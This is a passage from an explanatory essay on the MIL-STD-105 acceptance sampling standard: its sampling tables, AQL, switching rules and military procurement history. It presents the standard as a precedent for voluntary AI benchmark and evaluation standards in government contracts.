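# MIL-STD-105 as a precedent for voluntary AI evaluation standards

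## What are acceptance sampling and AI evaluation?

Acceptance sampling is a method of deciding whether to take a delivery of goods after inspecting only part of it. For example, the surest way to test an artillery shell is to fire it, but an army that tested every shell this way would have none left to use. If it tested none, it might not discover the duds until battle. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page from the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a similar example with bullets and adds that inspecting every item can cost too much or take too long. In 1950 the US military combined its sampling rules into a standard, MIL-STD-105, and civilian standards bodies later adopted its tables.

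AI evaluation means testing AI systems to find out what they can do and how reliably they do it. Complete testing is not feasible here either, though for a different reason. Nobody can list, let alone try, every request users will make of a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which responds to text with text). Developers, buyers and governments therefore give the model a limited set of tasks and draw conclusions from the results.

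### How a sampling plan works

A lot is a batch of units that the supplier delivers together and the buyer accepts or rejects together. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, advised against combining batches made from different materials or by different methods, since one decision would cover goods of unequal quality. A defective is a unit that fails a stated requirement. The inspector records only pass or fail for each unit, so the quality of a lot is measured by the fraction of its units that are defective. If 10 lamps out of 1,000 are too dim, the lot is 1% defective.

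The sample is the set of units that the inspector draws from the lot, and the theory assumes that the draw is random. Dodge and Romig described mixing numbered chips in a bowl, one for each unit, and drawing chips to choose which units to inspect.

A sampling plan consists of two numbers, the sample size $n$ and the acceptance number $c$. An inspector checks $n$ units from the lot, and the buyer accepts the lot if $c$ or fewer are defective and rejects it otherwise.

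Since the sample is only part of the lot, the buyer can go wrong in two ways. The sample may happen to catch the few defectives in a good lot, and the buyer then rejects it; the chance of this is the producer's risk. Or the sample may happen to miss most of the defectives in a bad lot, and the buyer then accepts it; the chance of this is the consumer's risk. Both risks follow from one formula, which NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* sets out. If the lot is much larger than the sample, and a fraction $p$ of its units are defective, the probability that the buyer accepts it is

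$$P_a = \sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

where $k$ is the number of defectives in the sample. The product $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the probability of drawing $k$ defectives and $n-k$ good units in one particular order. The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$, read "$n$ choose $k$", is the number of possible orders, and the sum runs over every number of defectives that the buyer would tolerate.

The operating characteristic curve is the graph of this probability against the lot's true defect rate. If an inspector checks 10 units and allows no defectives, the formula reduces to $(1-p)^{10}$, the chance that all ten units are good. The curve starts at 100%, because a lot without defectives always passes, and drops steeply at once. A lot that is 1% defective passes 90% of the time, one that is 5% defective passes 60% of the time, and one that is 6.7% defective passes half the time. The curve then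 flattens gradually, falling to 35% at a defect rate of 10%, 11% at 20% and 3% at 30%.

Suppose the buyer and the supplier agree that a lot with 1% defective is good and one with 10% is bad. If the buyer inspects ten units and accepts the lot only when none is defective, the producer's risk, the chance of rejecting a good lot, is about 10%. The consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a bad one, is 35%. Allowing one defective among the ten lowers the producer's risk to 0.4% but raises the consumer's risk to 74%. To reduce both, the buyer has to inspect more units. In an example from NIST, the buyer inspects 52 units and accepts the lot if no more than three are defective. That plan rejects only 0.2% of lots that are 1% defective and accepts 22% of lots that are 10% defective, but it requires inspecting about five times as many units.

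### Where the theory came from

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed this theory as engineers in the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, whose research arm was Bell Laboratories. They dated the idea of consumer's risk to 1924. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) showed how to protect a buyer from bad lots while spending as little as possible on inspection, and their 1941 paper supplied tables of ready-made plans.

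Dodge and Romig's 1941 paper gives the example of a buyer who receives lots of 1,000 units and wants no more than a 10% chance of accepting a lot that is 3% defective. Many plans meet that condition, such as inspecting 75 units and allowing no defectives, inspecting 170 and allowing two, or inspecting 325 and allowing six. The plans differ in how often they fail good lots. If the supplier's goods are normally 0.45% defective, the 75-unit plan fails 28.7% of lots and the 170-unit plan only 4.2%. Under Dodge and Romig's procedure, someone then had to inspect every remaining unit in a failed lot, so the smallest sample led to more inspection overall, with an average of 340 units inspected per lot, against 205 for the sample of 170.

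A buyer of shells cannot follow that procedure to the end, because inspecting the rest of a failed lot would destroy it. Dodge and Romig therefore meant their tables mainly for tests that leave the product intact. The same probability formula applies to destructive tests, but the shell buyer has to refuse the failed lot or find another use for it. The telephone engineers had used acceptance sampling for well over a decade before the wartime testing of bullets, which NIST describes as its original application.

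In recollections that the American Society for Quality (ASQ) reproduces, Dodge also advised, "If you want a method or system used, keep it simple!" He recalled proposing samples of five instead of four for shop use because five is easier to divide by. MIL-STD-105 later did much to simplify sampling, since a buyer could look up a plan in its tables without using the formula.

### What an AI benchmark is

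A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a metric, the rule that turns a system's answers into a score. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) takes this definition from a much-cited 2021 paper by Raji and colleagues. An item is one task in the set, such as an exam question. A benchmark suite is a collection of benchmarks whose results a developer or tester reports together.

Running a model on a benchmark is mostly automated. A program sends each item to the model, stores the answer and passes it to a grader. For a multiple-choice item, the grader can be a few lines of code that compare the model's choice with the answer key. Open-ended tasks have many possible good answers, so testers often write a rubric listing what an answer must contain to earn each mark and have a second language model apply it.

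*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking such an AI judge against human graders on a representative sample of answers. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It also recommends giving the model each item several times, because its answers may vary. Testers should also record the settings, because a model that spends more effort on reasoning generally scores higher, so two testers using the same items and the same model can get different results.

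*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), for example, is a benchmark of very hard academic questions, some multiple-choice and others requiring an exact answer. A standard instruction tells the model to write out its reasoning and then a final answer, which OpenAI's GPT-4o model checks against the correct one. The benchmark's makers tried each candidate question on several leading models of the time. An exact-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. Because the questions were selected for difficulty rather than drawn at random, a score can rank models against each other but does not estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

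The usual score is the percentage of items the model answers correctly. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes two things this score might measure: how well the model does on these particular items, and how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The second is closer to what a buyer of shells wants to know about a lot. It is also less certain, because the benchmark contains only some of the questions its writers could have asked.

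Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It inflates the score because the model may recall answers it could not have worked out. Held-out items are test items that the tester keeps from developers so that nobody can train a model on them. In July 2026, NIST started a programme that tests models on held-out items. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), outside organisations contribute private datasets, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores. The programme began with three tests and results for one model.

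### Who uses the scores

Developers use benchmark scores to guide their work and promote their models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that a test runs without direct human intervention and that developers consider benchmarks comparatively cheap, so they may run them regularly while building a model. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), benchmark scores appear in press releases and regulatory filings, and a claim that a model is "state of the art" nearly always means that it scored highest on some set of test items. Journalists repeat the scores, and operators and regulators look to evaluations for signs that a system is ready for use.

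NIST's January 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, names procurement specialists and business decision-makers as users of evaluation reports. It is less clear how much a score helps them decide. *More than Marketing?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 people who work with AI in academia, industry and policy. They were comfortable using benchmarks to compare models. When choosing a model for real use, those in product and policy work often found the existing benchmarks insufficient, and they built private benchmarks or turned to other kinds of evaluation. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but an organisation that builds its own test takes on work that might be done once for many buyers under a shared plan.

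A shared plan would need a rule for acting on the result, which most benchmarks lack. Dodge and Romig used the number of defectives in a sample only to decide whether to accept the lot or inspect further, not to estimate the lot's quality. A benchmark produces a score, but the buyer still has to decide what score is good enough. An evaluation plan, the AI counterpart of a sampling plan, would specify in advance the tasks and their number, how to run and grade them, and what result counts as a pass.

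### Standards, contracts and laws

A voluntary standard is a published method that people may follow or ignore. A contract term binds the parties who agreed to it, so a supplier whose contract names a sampling plan has to deliver lots that pass. A legal requirement comes from a statute or regulation and binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it.

The same method can appear in all of these roles. The US government issued the fourth version of its military standard, MIL-STD-105D, in 1963. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* records that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) adopted it in 1971 and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 1974, with minor changes. These civilian versions are voluntary consensus standards, which private bodies maintain through an open process and which bind only where a law or contract adopts them. In practice,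 many firms have little choice. The preface to an acceptance sampling textbook from SQC Online describes their use as "frequently a requirement". Sampling plans also appear in regulation. A section of the US federal agricultural regulations, reprinted by CustomsMobile, gives an operating characteristic curve for each plan in its tables.

AI evaluation has its own voluntary documents. NIST offers its draft practices for voluntary adoption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act as non-binding. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code.

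A voluntary method can also become a procurement default, which contracts use unless someone argues for another, without any law requiring it. The buyer doesn't have to design and defend a test, and a supplier who has worked with the method before knows what to expect. MIL-STD-105 was such a default for decades. The question for AI is whether a ready-made evaluation plan could become one too, even though AI tests go out of date quickly and developers can prepare their models for them.

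## How did a buyer get a test plan from MIL-STD-105?

To get a sampling plan from MIL-STD-105, a buyer used two tables. The first gave a letter for the size of the lot. The second gave the number of units to inspect and the number of defectives to tolerate, based on that letter and the buyer's quality requirement. The buyer then followed a short set of rules for when to inspect later lots more strictly or more lightly. The procedure changed little between edition D (1963) and edition E (1989), both issued by the Department of Defense as *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes*.

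### Looking up a plan

Suppose a buyer receives lots of 1,000 lamps and considers an average of 1% defective satisfactory. The first table has a row for each of 15 ranges of lot size and a column for each of seven inspection levels. The level determines how large a sample to take from a lot of a given size. Level II applies unless there is a reason to choose another. The buyer's lots fall in the row for 501 to 1,200 units, where the letter under level II is J.

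Each letter stands for a sample size, from 2 units for A to 2,000 for R, and J stands for 80. The second table has a row for each letter and a column for each acceptable quality level (AQL), the highest average defect rate that the buyer treats as satisfactory over a series of lots. For row J and an AQL of 1.0%, the table gives an acceptance number of 2 and a rejection number of 3. So the inspector tests 80 lamps drawn at random, and the buyer accepts the lot if two or fewer are defective and rejects it if three or more are.

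Some cells of the second table contain an arrow instead of numbers. For example, a lot of 200 lamps has the letter G, which stands for a sample of 32 units, but the table has no plan for G at an AQL of 1.0%. The arrow points to the next letter, H, and the buyer has to use H's sample size as well as its acceptance number. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, works through this case and gives a sample of 50 units with one defective allowed.

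The buyer could also choose between three types of plan. The plan above is a single sampling plan, in which the buyer decides after one sample. In a double sampling plan for the same lot, the inspector first draws 50 lamps. The buyer accepts the lot if none is defective and rejects it if three or more are. If one or two are defective, the inspector draws another 50, and the buyer accepts the lot if the two samples contain three or fewer defective lamps in total. When 1% of the lamps are defective, the inspector draws 69 lamps on average, compared with 80 under the single plan. Multiple sampling works the same way but uses up to seven smaller samples. The Department of Defense expected users to weigh the benefit of drawing fewer units against the extra administrative work of double and multiple sampling.

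### What the example plan accepts

The formula from the previous section gives the chance that a lot passes. With 80 lamps, two defectives allowed and a true defect rate of 1%, it has three terms, for zero, one and two defectives in the sample:

$$P_a = 0.99^{80} + 80\,(0.01)(0.99)^{79} + 3160\,(0.01)^2(0.99)^{78} \approx 0.448 + 0.362 + 0.144 \approx 0.95$$

The buyer therefore accepts about 95% of lots that are 1% defective. The formula is not quite exact for a lot as small as 1,000, and if such a lot contains exactly ten defectives, the chance of accepting it is 96%.

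For worse lots, the same formula gives a chance of acceptance of 78% at a defect rate of 2%, 57% at 3%, 23% at 5% and 10% at 6.5%. A buyer could read these chances from the operating characteristic curve that the standard included for each single sampling plan under normal inspection.

The inspection level changes these chances. At an AQL of 1.0%, a lot of 1,000 leads to the following plans:

| Inspection level | Units inspected | Acceptance number | Chance of accepting a lot 1% defective | Chance of accepting a lot 5% defective |
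|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 50 | 1 | 91% | 28% |
| II | 80 | 2 | 95% | 23% |
| III | 125 | 3 | 96% | 12% |

Moving from level II to level III adds 45 lamps to the sample from each lot and roughly halves the chance of accepting a lot that is 5% defective, but it hardly affects a good supplier.

The four other levels, S-1 to S-4, are for cases where the sample has to be small and the buyer can accept large risks, as a buyer of shells might. At level S-1, a lot of 1,000 has the letter C, which stands for a sample of five units, and the sample never exceeds eight units, however large the lot. In 1989 the Department of Defense added a warning that such a level is no use with a strict AQL. The smallest sample for an AQL of 0.10% is 125 units, so the arrows would lead the buyer back to a large sample.

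Sample size grows much more slowly than lot size. At level II, the code letter for a lot of 1,000 stands for 80 units, or 8% of the lot, while the letter for a lot of 35,000 stands for 315 units, or 0.9%. The precision of a random sample depends mostly on its size and hardly at all on its share of the lot. Large lots are therefore cheaper to inspect per unit, provided the goods in them are alike.

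### What the AQL means

An AQL of 1.0% means that the buyer will accept most of the lots from a supplier whose average is no worse than 1% defective. It doesn't guarantee that the buyer will reject worse lots. In the example, more than one in five lots that are 5% defective still pass.

*Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes* (Brown and Rutemiller, 1974) puts the chance of accepting a lot exactly at the AQL between about 89% and 99%, depending on the plan. The chance is generally higher for larger samples. This matches SQC Online's description, which says the tables hold the supplier's risk between 1% and 10%, while buyers control their own risk through the inspection level.

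In a note beside the definition, the Department of Defense warned that the AQL alone "does not describe the protection to the consumer" for individual lots, and it referred readers to the operating characteristic curve. The AQL is more informative about a long series of lots, but only if the buyer also follows the rules for changing the strictness of inspection.

The standard included a procedure for a buyer who receives a single lot, a case the tables were not designed for. The buyer chooses a limiting quality, meaning a defect rate that should rarely be accepted, and a consumer's risk, usually 10% or 5%. The buyer then uses further tables, which give the limiting quality of each plan, to pick one that is strict enough. The 80-lamp plan has a limiting quality of about 6.5% at a consumer's risk of 10%. If the buyer wants no more than a 10% chance of accepting lamps that are 5% defective,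 that plan is too weak, and so is the 125-lamp plan. The next plan in the same column, 200 lamps with five defectives allowed, lowers the chance to 6%. The buyer has to inspect two and a half times as many lamps as in the 80-lamp plan because there is no series of lots to learn from.

In 1963 the Department of Defense stated that even an AQL above zero gave the supplier no right to knowingly supply a defective unit. In 1989 it dropped the word "knowingly", so the AQL gave no right to supply any defective unit. The 1963 text also let the buyer refuse any defective unit found, even in a lot that passed. A supplier could resubmit a rejected lot only after checking every unit in it and removing or repairing the defective ones.

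The AQL had to be one of 26 values in the table, which run from 0.010 to 1,000, each roughly 1.5 to 1.7 times the one before. Values above 10 apply only to defects per hundred units, a measure that counts every defect separately and can exceed 100 because one unit can have several defects. A buyer who wanted an AQL of 1.2% had to use 1.0% or 1.5% instead, or do without the tables.

### Switching between normal, tightened and reduced inspection

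A buyer starts inspecting a new supplier's lots under the normal plan. If the buyer rejects two of any five consecutive lots, it switches to tightened inspection. Only the first inspection of a lot counts, so a supplier cannot improve its record by repairing rejected lots and resubmitting them. In 1989 the Department of Defense reworded the rule as two rejections in "2, 3, 4, or 5 consecutive lots", which makes clear that the buyer does not have to wait for the fifth lot before switching.

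If 1% of a supplier's lamps are defective, the chance of having two or more lots rejected out of five is about 2%, compared with 99% if 5% are defective.

In the lamp example, the inspector still draws 80 units under tightened inspection, but the acceptance number falls from two to one. The buyer now accepts 81% of lots that are 1% defective, instead of 95%. The share accepted falls from 23% to 9% for lots that are 5% defective, and from 10% to 3% for lots 6.5% defective. Tightened inspection sometimes requires a larger sample instead. For a lot of 200 lamps, the inspector draws 80 units instead of 50, and the acceptance number stays at one.

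The buyer returns to normal inspection after accepting five lots in a row on the tightened plan. This is hard even for a good supplier. If each lot is 1% defective and has an 81% chance of passing, the chance that the next five all pass is 35%. At a defect rate of 5%, that chance is about five in a million.

Reduced inspection rewards a good record, and the 1963 text set four conditions for it:

- The buyer has accepted each of the last ten lots under normal inspection.
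- The samples from those lots contained no more defectives in total than a limit given in another table.
- Production is steady.
- The authority responsible for inspection considers the change desirable.

In the lamp example, the ten samples contain 800 lamps, and the limit is four defectives. A supplier whose lamps are exactly 1% defective would average eight defectives and have about a one-in-ten chance of meeting the limit, so a supplier has to do clearly better than the AQL to qualify often.

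Under the reduced plan for letter J, the buyer tests only 32 lamps. The buyer accepts the lot if no more than one is defective and rejects it if three or more are. If exactly two are defective, the buyer accepts the lot but returns to normal inspection for the next lot. A rejected lot or an interruption in production also ends reduced inspection.

### When sampling stops

A supplier could not stay on tightened inspection indefinitely. Under the 1963 rule, if ten lots in a row remained on tightened inspection, the buyer was to stop using the standard until the supplier had improved the goods. In 1989 the Department of Defense changed the rule so that sampling stopped once the buyer had rejected five lots in total during one period of tightened inspection. Sampling could resume only after corrective action, and then on the tightened plan.

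The 1989 rule stopped fewer good suppliers and stopped bad ones sooner. In the lamp example, suppose a supplier exactly at the AQL is put on tightened inspection by bad luck. Under the 1963 rule, the supplier needs five acceptances in a row within ten lots and has about a 32% chance of failing to get them. Under the 1989 rule, the supplier can start a new run after each of the first four rejections, and the chance of a stop falls to 12%. If 5% of a supplier's lamps are defective, a stop is almost certain under either rule, but it takes ten lots under the 1963 rule and an average of five or six under the 1989 rule.

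The Japanese Standards Association had adopted the same count of five rejections years earlier. *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics of the MIL-STD-105D Sampling Scheme* (Brown and Rutemiller, 1975) describes it as one of a set of changes prompted by complaints, especially from Japanese manufacturers, that the American rules were too severe on goods near the AQL. Critics also found the rules hard to learn and administer, particularly those for reduced inspection. Brown and Rutemiller proposed dropping the table of limits and counting only accepted and rejected lots. They calculated that this would reject fewer good lots than the American rules and about as many bad ones.

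### What the rules achieve together

A buyer who follows all the rules moves between three plans, so no single operating characteristic curve describes the result. In 1978 Schilling and Sheesley, two statisticians at General Electric, published a two-part study of the whole system. They called the switching rules "an integral and necessary part" of it. The second part gave full tables of the chance of acceptance, the average sample size, the total amount of inspection and the average quality of the goods after inspection, assuming the buyer follows the rules. Users could then judge the system as its designers meant it to work, rather than judging each plan separately.

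Brown and Rutemiller had calculated similar figures for the 1963 rules, including the stopping rule. They treated the sequence of lots as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current state, here the type of inspection in force and the recent record. The table below compares their results for letter J and an AQL of 1.0% with the results of using one plan throughout, calculated from the formula above.

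| True defect rate | Accepted, normal plan only | Accepted, tightened plan only | Accepted, all rules, until sampling stops | Average number of lots before sampling stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 94% | 99.8% | 664,173 |
| 1% | 95% | 81% | 96% | 661 |
| 2% | 78% | 52% | 67% | 25 |
| 3% | 57% | 30% | 40% | 15 |
| 4% | 37% | 17% | 22% | 13 |

A good supplier does slightly better under the rules than under the normal plan alone, because reduced inspection is more lenient. A poor supplier does worse on each lot and soon triggers the stopping rule. With one lot a week, a supplier with a 1% defect rate would go almost 13 years on average before a stop, and one with a 2% rate would go about six months. A doubled defect rate is hard to detect in one sample of 80 lamps but clear in a record of 25 lots.

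The buyer also has to test more when the supplier's quality is worse. According to Brown and Rutemiller, an inspector tests an average of 38 lamps per lot when 0.5% of the supplier's lamps are defective, 65 at 1% and the full 80 at 2%.

These figures still overstate how often the buyer accepts a poor supplier's lots, because they leave out the lots that arrive after a stop. In their 1975 paper, Brown and Rutemiller assumed that the buyer would treat the next ten lots as rejected and have every unit in them inspected. In their figures for a closely matching plan, with a sample of 200 units, an acceptance number of two and an AQL of 0.4%, the buyer accepts 95% of lots at the AQL, 48% at twice the AQL and 24% at three times the AQL. The calculation assumes a constant defect rate, whereas a real supplier would presumably try to improve before or after a stop.

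All of this depends on the buyer keeping records and acting on them. A buyer who looks up the normal plan once and uses it for every lot will keep accepting 78% of lots at twice the AQL. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, when users skip the switching rules, the supplier loses protection against the rejection of good lots, and the buyer loses both protection against bad lots and the smaller samples that reduced inspection allows. A single plan still has a known chance of catching a bad lot, and the standard included instructions for choosing one for an isolated lot, so SQC Online overstates the problem when it calls a constant plan that ignores the history of earlier lots "useless". But a buyer who relies on a single plan has to choose it for its limiting quality, and the usual lookup by AQL doesn't do that.

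### Classes of defect

A buyer would not want to tolerate every failure to meet the specification equally, so the Department of Defense divided defects into three classes. A critical defect is likely to make the product dangerous to people who use, maintain or depend on it, or to stop a major item such as a ship, aircraft or missile from doing its job. A major defect is likely to cause a failure or make the unit much less useful for its purpose. A minor defect is unlikely to have much effect on use. In a lamp, faulty insulation that could electrocute someone might be critical, a bulb that does not light might be major, and a scratched base might be minor.

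The buyer could set a different AQL for each class of defect and apply them all to the same sample. With an AQL of 1.0% for major defects and 4.0% for minor ones, the inspector still draws 80 lamps. The buyer rejects the lot if three or more have major defects or if eight or more have only minor ones. The switching rules apply to each class separately, so a supplier could be on tightened inspection for scratches and normal inspection for bulbs.

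Sampling is a poor way to find rare and dangerous defects. If five lamps in a lot of 1,000 have faulty insulation, a random sample of 80 misses all five about two times in three. In 1963 the Department of Defense therefore gave the buyer rights that, in effect, let it set the tables aside for critical defects. The buyer could make the supplier inspect every unit for them, or inspect every unit itself and reject the lot as soon as it found one. It could also sample every lot and reject any whose sample contained even one critical defect.

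The 1989 text kept the definition of a critical defect but had no such clause. In it, the Department of Defense treated the tables as a tool for the contractor's own inspection and left the government's acceptance of the goods to the contract.

### What the buyer still had to decide

The buyer looked up the lot size and the AQL in the standard's tables, which gave the number of units to inspect and the number of defectives to allow. The standard's rules specified when to tighten inspection and when to stop it. The supplier could use the same tables and get the same plan. The statistician John Cook describes the plans as objective and suited to checklists, and considers their lack of nuance both their biggest strength and biggest weakness.

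Other choices had defaults. Inspection began at level II and on the normal plan. Under the 1963 text, the buyer or another authority named in the contract could change either default. That authority also had to approve how the supplier grouped units into lots. In 1989 the Department of Defense moved the choice of inspection level to the contractor's written procedures.

The AQL had no default. NIST notes that the system assumes buyer and supplier completely agree on this number, but the tables don't help them choose it. A sensible choice depends on the cost of inspecting a unit, replacing a defective and finding a defect later, and the plans include none of these costs. Brown and Rutemiller showed how to add them. In one of their examples, the lots contain 100 units, 4% of them defective, and a defective costs $10 to replace if an inspector finds it and $30 if it turns up later in production.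 With an AQL of 4%, inspection and defectives together cost $1.36 per unit, against $1.60 for inspecting everything. The result depends on costs that differ for every product and buyer, so a general table could not include them.

The buyer also had to define a defect and how to test for it, because the standard didn't set requirements for the product. For the lamps, someone had to choose the minimum brightness, the voltage at which to measure it and the instrument to use. Two buyers could use the same plan, with a sample of 80 lamps and an acceptance number of two, and still reach opposite decisions about the same lot if one counted lamps below 700 lumens as defective and the other counted lamps below 750.

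## How did MIL-STD-105 become the default in contracts?

The US military made MIL-STD-105 the default by ordering its own departments to use it and writing it into their contracts, so suppliers that wanted the work had to follow it. Its sampling tables date from the Second World War, when the Army and Navy were buying far more goods than they could test one by one. Civilian buyers and standards bodies later adopted the tables without being ordered to, and their reasons are harder to establish.

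### The Army's problem with ammunition

The Bell engineers had a working theory of acceptance sampling by the late 1920s, and in the 1930s they promoted it through American engineering and standards societies. But by 1937 only a dozen or so mass-production industries in the United States routinely used statistical quality control, which includes acceptance sampling. Most engineers thought their own product was a special case. British manufacturers moved faster and applied the methods to goods including coal, textiles, spectacle glass and lamps.

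The US Army had a stronger reason to be interested, because many of its tests destroyed the goods. Leslie Simon, an Ordnance officer, was directing sampling at Picatinny Arsenal, an ammunition plant in New Jersey, by 1934. In 1936 Bell Laboratories was invited to work on wartime quality standards with the Army Ordnance Department and the American Standards Association, the forerunner of ANSI.

By 1941 Simon was at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, where the Army test-fired ammunition. Reed and Simon (1941), in *The Adjustment of Lot Sizes of Ammunition and Ammunition Components*, pointed out that specifications at the time often set the sample as a fixed share of the lot, so a manufacturer could shrink the sample by delivering smaller lots. They wrote that the poorer manufacturers preferred small lots for this reason, and because they lost less when the Army rejected one.

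When inspectors test a fixed percentage of each lot, a manufacturer can make each lot much more likely to pass by delivering smaller lots. Suppose a specification requires inspectors to test 1% of each lot and allows no failures, and 5% of a manufacturer's shells are defective. If the manufacturer delivers 10,000 shells as one lot, inspectors test 100 of them, and the lot has a 0.6% chance of passing. If it delivers the same shells as ten lots of 1,000, inspectors test ten from each, and each lot has a 60% chance of passing.

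Reed and Simon recommended increasing the sample roughly with the square root of the lot size. Inspectors would keep the existing sample size for lots of fewer than 5,000 rounds, increase it by half for lots of up to 10,000, and double it for lots of up to 20,000. They also wanted the Army to base inspection partly on a manufacturer's record. A new manufacturer's first lot would contain only about 2,500 rounds, of which inspectors would test 50, while a manufacturer with a long run of uniform lots could have some requirements waived. MIL-STD-105 later included both ideas, with sample sizes that grew more slowly than lot sizes and switching rules that took a manufacturer's record into account, although its designers may have reached them independently.

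The old rules had let a lot of bad ammunition through. The Army had to condemn part of its war reserve. Reed and Simon reported that about half of the condemned ammunition had deteriorated in storage and the other half "was never any good". They also noted that the Army could not set aside terms already in a contract. Better sampling rules would therefore fully protect the Army only once they were in the contracts.

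### The wartime tables

American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 85,000 in 1943, and orders for other equipment grew too. The Quartermaster Corps, which bought the Army's clothing, found that its laboratory in Philadelphia was too small for the volume of testing, according to Backer, a technologist at the depot there.

Inspecting every unit was slow and missed some defective units. The Canadian Bureau of Mines' *Interpreting Observations* (1943) quotes G. D. Edwards of the US War Department, who wrote that an inspector who has looked at 9,000 cartridges can no longer tell whether the next one has the discoloration that shows proper heat treatment. The Bureau added that many inspectors and manufacturers still did not know that statistical methods existed. Many inspectors also assumed that each lot exactly matched its sample.

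*The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) names Edwards, Dodge and Romig as Bell Laboratories' most prolific contributors to early sampling plans. Dodge became a consultant to the Secretary of War and, according to ASQ's *Harold F. Dodge*, was in the small group that developed the Army Ordnance sampling tables. The tables came out in 1942 and already used an AQL and tightened inspection. A supplier whose goods were worse than the AQL had to take back a large share of its lots, which gave it a reason to improve its goods.

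Quality Magazine traces MIL-STD-105 to the inspection tables that the Army Service Forces, the Army's wartime supply command, issued in 1942 and 1943. The Navy developed its own tables, and in 1945 the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, a wartime team of statisticians, prepared a sampling manual for the Navy. One member, Abraham Wald, had developed sequential sampling, in which an inspector tests one unit at a time and decides after each whether to accept the lot, reject it or continue. The multiple-sampling plans in MIL-STD-105 apply the same idea to groups of units.

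The Army taught people to use its tables as it introduced them. Dodge taught at more than 30 training conferences for Army Ordnance, ASQ reports. In 1942 Stanford University gave an intensive course to staff from war industries and military purchasing agencies. The War Production Board, which oversaw American war industry, then set up a national programme in which university teachers trained key staff, who then trained inspectors in their own plants. By June 1945 *Sampling for quality control* (1945), by the Quartermaster General of the Army, was available in a special edition for inspectors. The Board's programme also encouraged neighbouring firms to form local groups, and in 1946 seventeen of these groups merged to form the American Society for Quality Control, now ASQ.

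### From several tables to one standard

At the end of the war the Army and the Navy still had separate tables, so a firm that sold to both could face two sampling plans for the same product. In 1949, after Congress had united the services under one defence establishment, they issued a joint standard, JAN-STD-105, based largely on the Columbia tables. Document Center's *MIL-STD-105*, a reseller's record, dates the first edition to 16 February of that year. The Department of Defense published edition A of MIL-STD-105 on 11 September 1950. Editions B and C followed in 1958 and 1961.

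The older tables stayed in use for years after MIL-STD-105 appeared. In the 1958 paper *Quality Control*, Dertien, a Navy commander studying business administration, described statistical quality control as standard procedure in the Department of Defense's acceptance inspection. But Dertien's list of the tables that industrial firms used most, written eight years after edition A, does not mention MIL-STD-105 by name. It contains the Dodge–Romig tables, the Army Ordnance tables, Wald's sequential plans and the Navy plans. In 1974 Brown and Rutemiller wrote that edition D dominated pass-or-fail sampling in the western world. If both descriptions are right, the standard overtook its rivals in private industry during the 1960s or early 1970s. This dating is only approximate because neither source cited a survey of users.

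The Department of Defense credited edition D to a working group from the armed services of America, Britain and Canada, with help from American and European quality control organisations. The edition's international designation was ABC-STD-105, after the three countries' initials. W. R. Pabst, who edited the standards section of the *Journal of Quality Technology*, attributed much of the theory directly to the British statistician David Hill and only indirectly to Dodge.

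The three-country agreement also made the text harder to change. Before revising or cancelling edition D, the American services had to inform their standardisation offices so the offices could deal with the agreement. The Department of Defense had issued three new editions between 1958 and 1963, but it did not replace edition D until 1989. This helped users, who could keep the same tables, training and records for 26 years.

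### How the standard entered a contract

The Department of Defense used different mechanisms for its own staff and for suppliers. On the cover page of the 1963 edition, it declared the standard "mandatory for use" by the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Defense Supply Agency, which bought common supplies for all the services. This order bound the department's own buyers and inspectors but placed no duty on private firms.

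The first clause of MIL-STD-105 set out how the standard became binding on a supplier. When the "responsible authority" specified the standard, it had to be cited in the contract, the product specification, the inspection instructions or another document, and the clause stated that the standard's provisions "shall govern". One of those documents also had to name the responsible authority. The acceptable quality level (AQL) was then set in the contract or by that authority.

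The clause saved the parties a great deal of drafting and negotiation. A contract for the lots of lamps in the previous section could specify, for example, "inspect under MIL-STD-105D, level II, AQL 1.0% for major defects", and anyone with the tables could work out the sampling plan. The same line brought in the switching rules, the conditions for resubmitting a rejected lot and the buyer's right to refuse any defective unit. It also required the supplier to provide storage space for each lot and people to handle the goods while inspectors drew samples.

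The order to the departments did not put the standard into every contract, because the clause applied only when the responsible authority specified it. But the cover page and the clause together seem to mean that a military buyer who wanted pass-or-fail sampling had to use these tables rather than invent a plan or let the supplier propose one, which made the standard the default in procurement.

The standard was voluntary for suppliers only in that no law required them to follow it. Firms that sold nothing to the military could ignore it, but a bidder for a military contract that refused to use it would probably lose the contract. The pressure was strongest on firms with few other customers. In 1989 the Department of Defense softened the order to its own staff and described edition E as "approved for use", but suppliers were still bound by the standard if their contracts named it.

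A government could make an AI evaluation plan binding in the same way. It would have to order its agencies to use the plan and name it in their contracts, but it would not need a law covering every developer. The plan would bind only developers that sell to those agencies, so its influence would depend on how much developers want the business.

### Civilian and international versions

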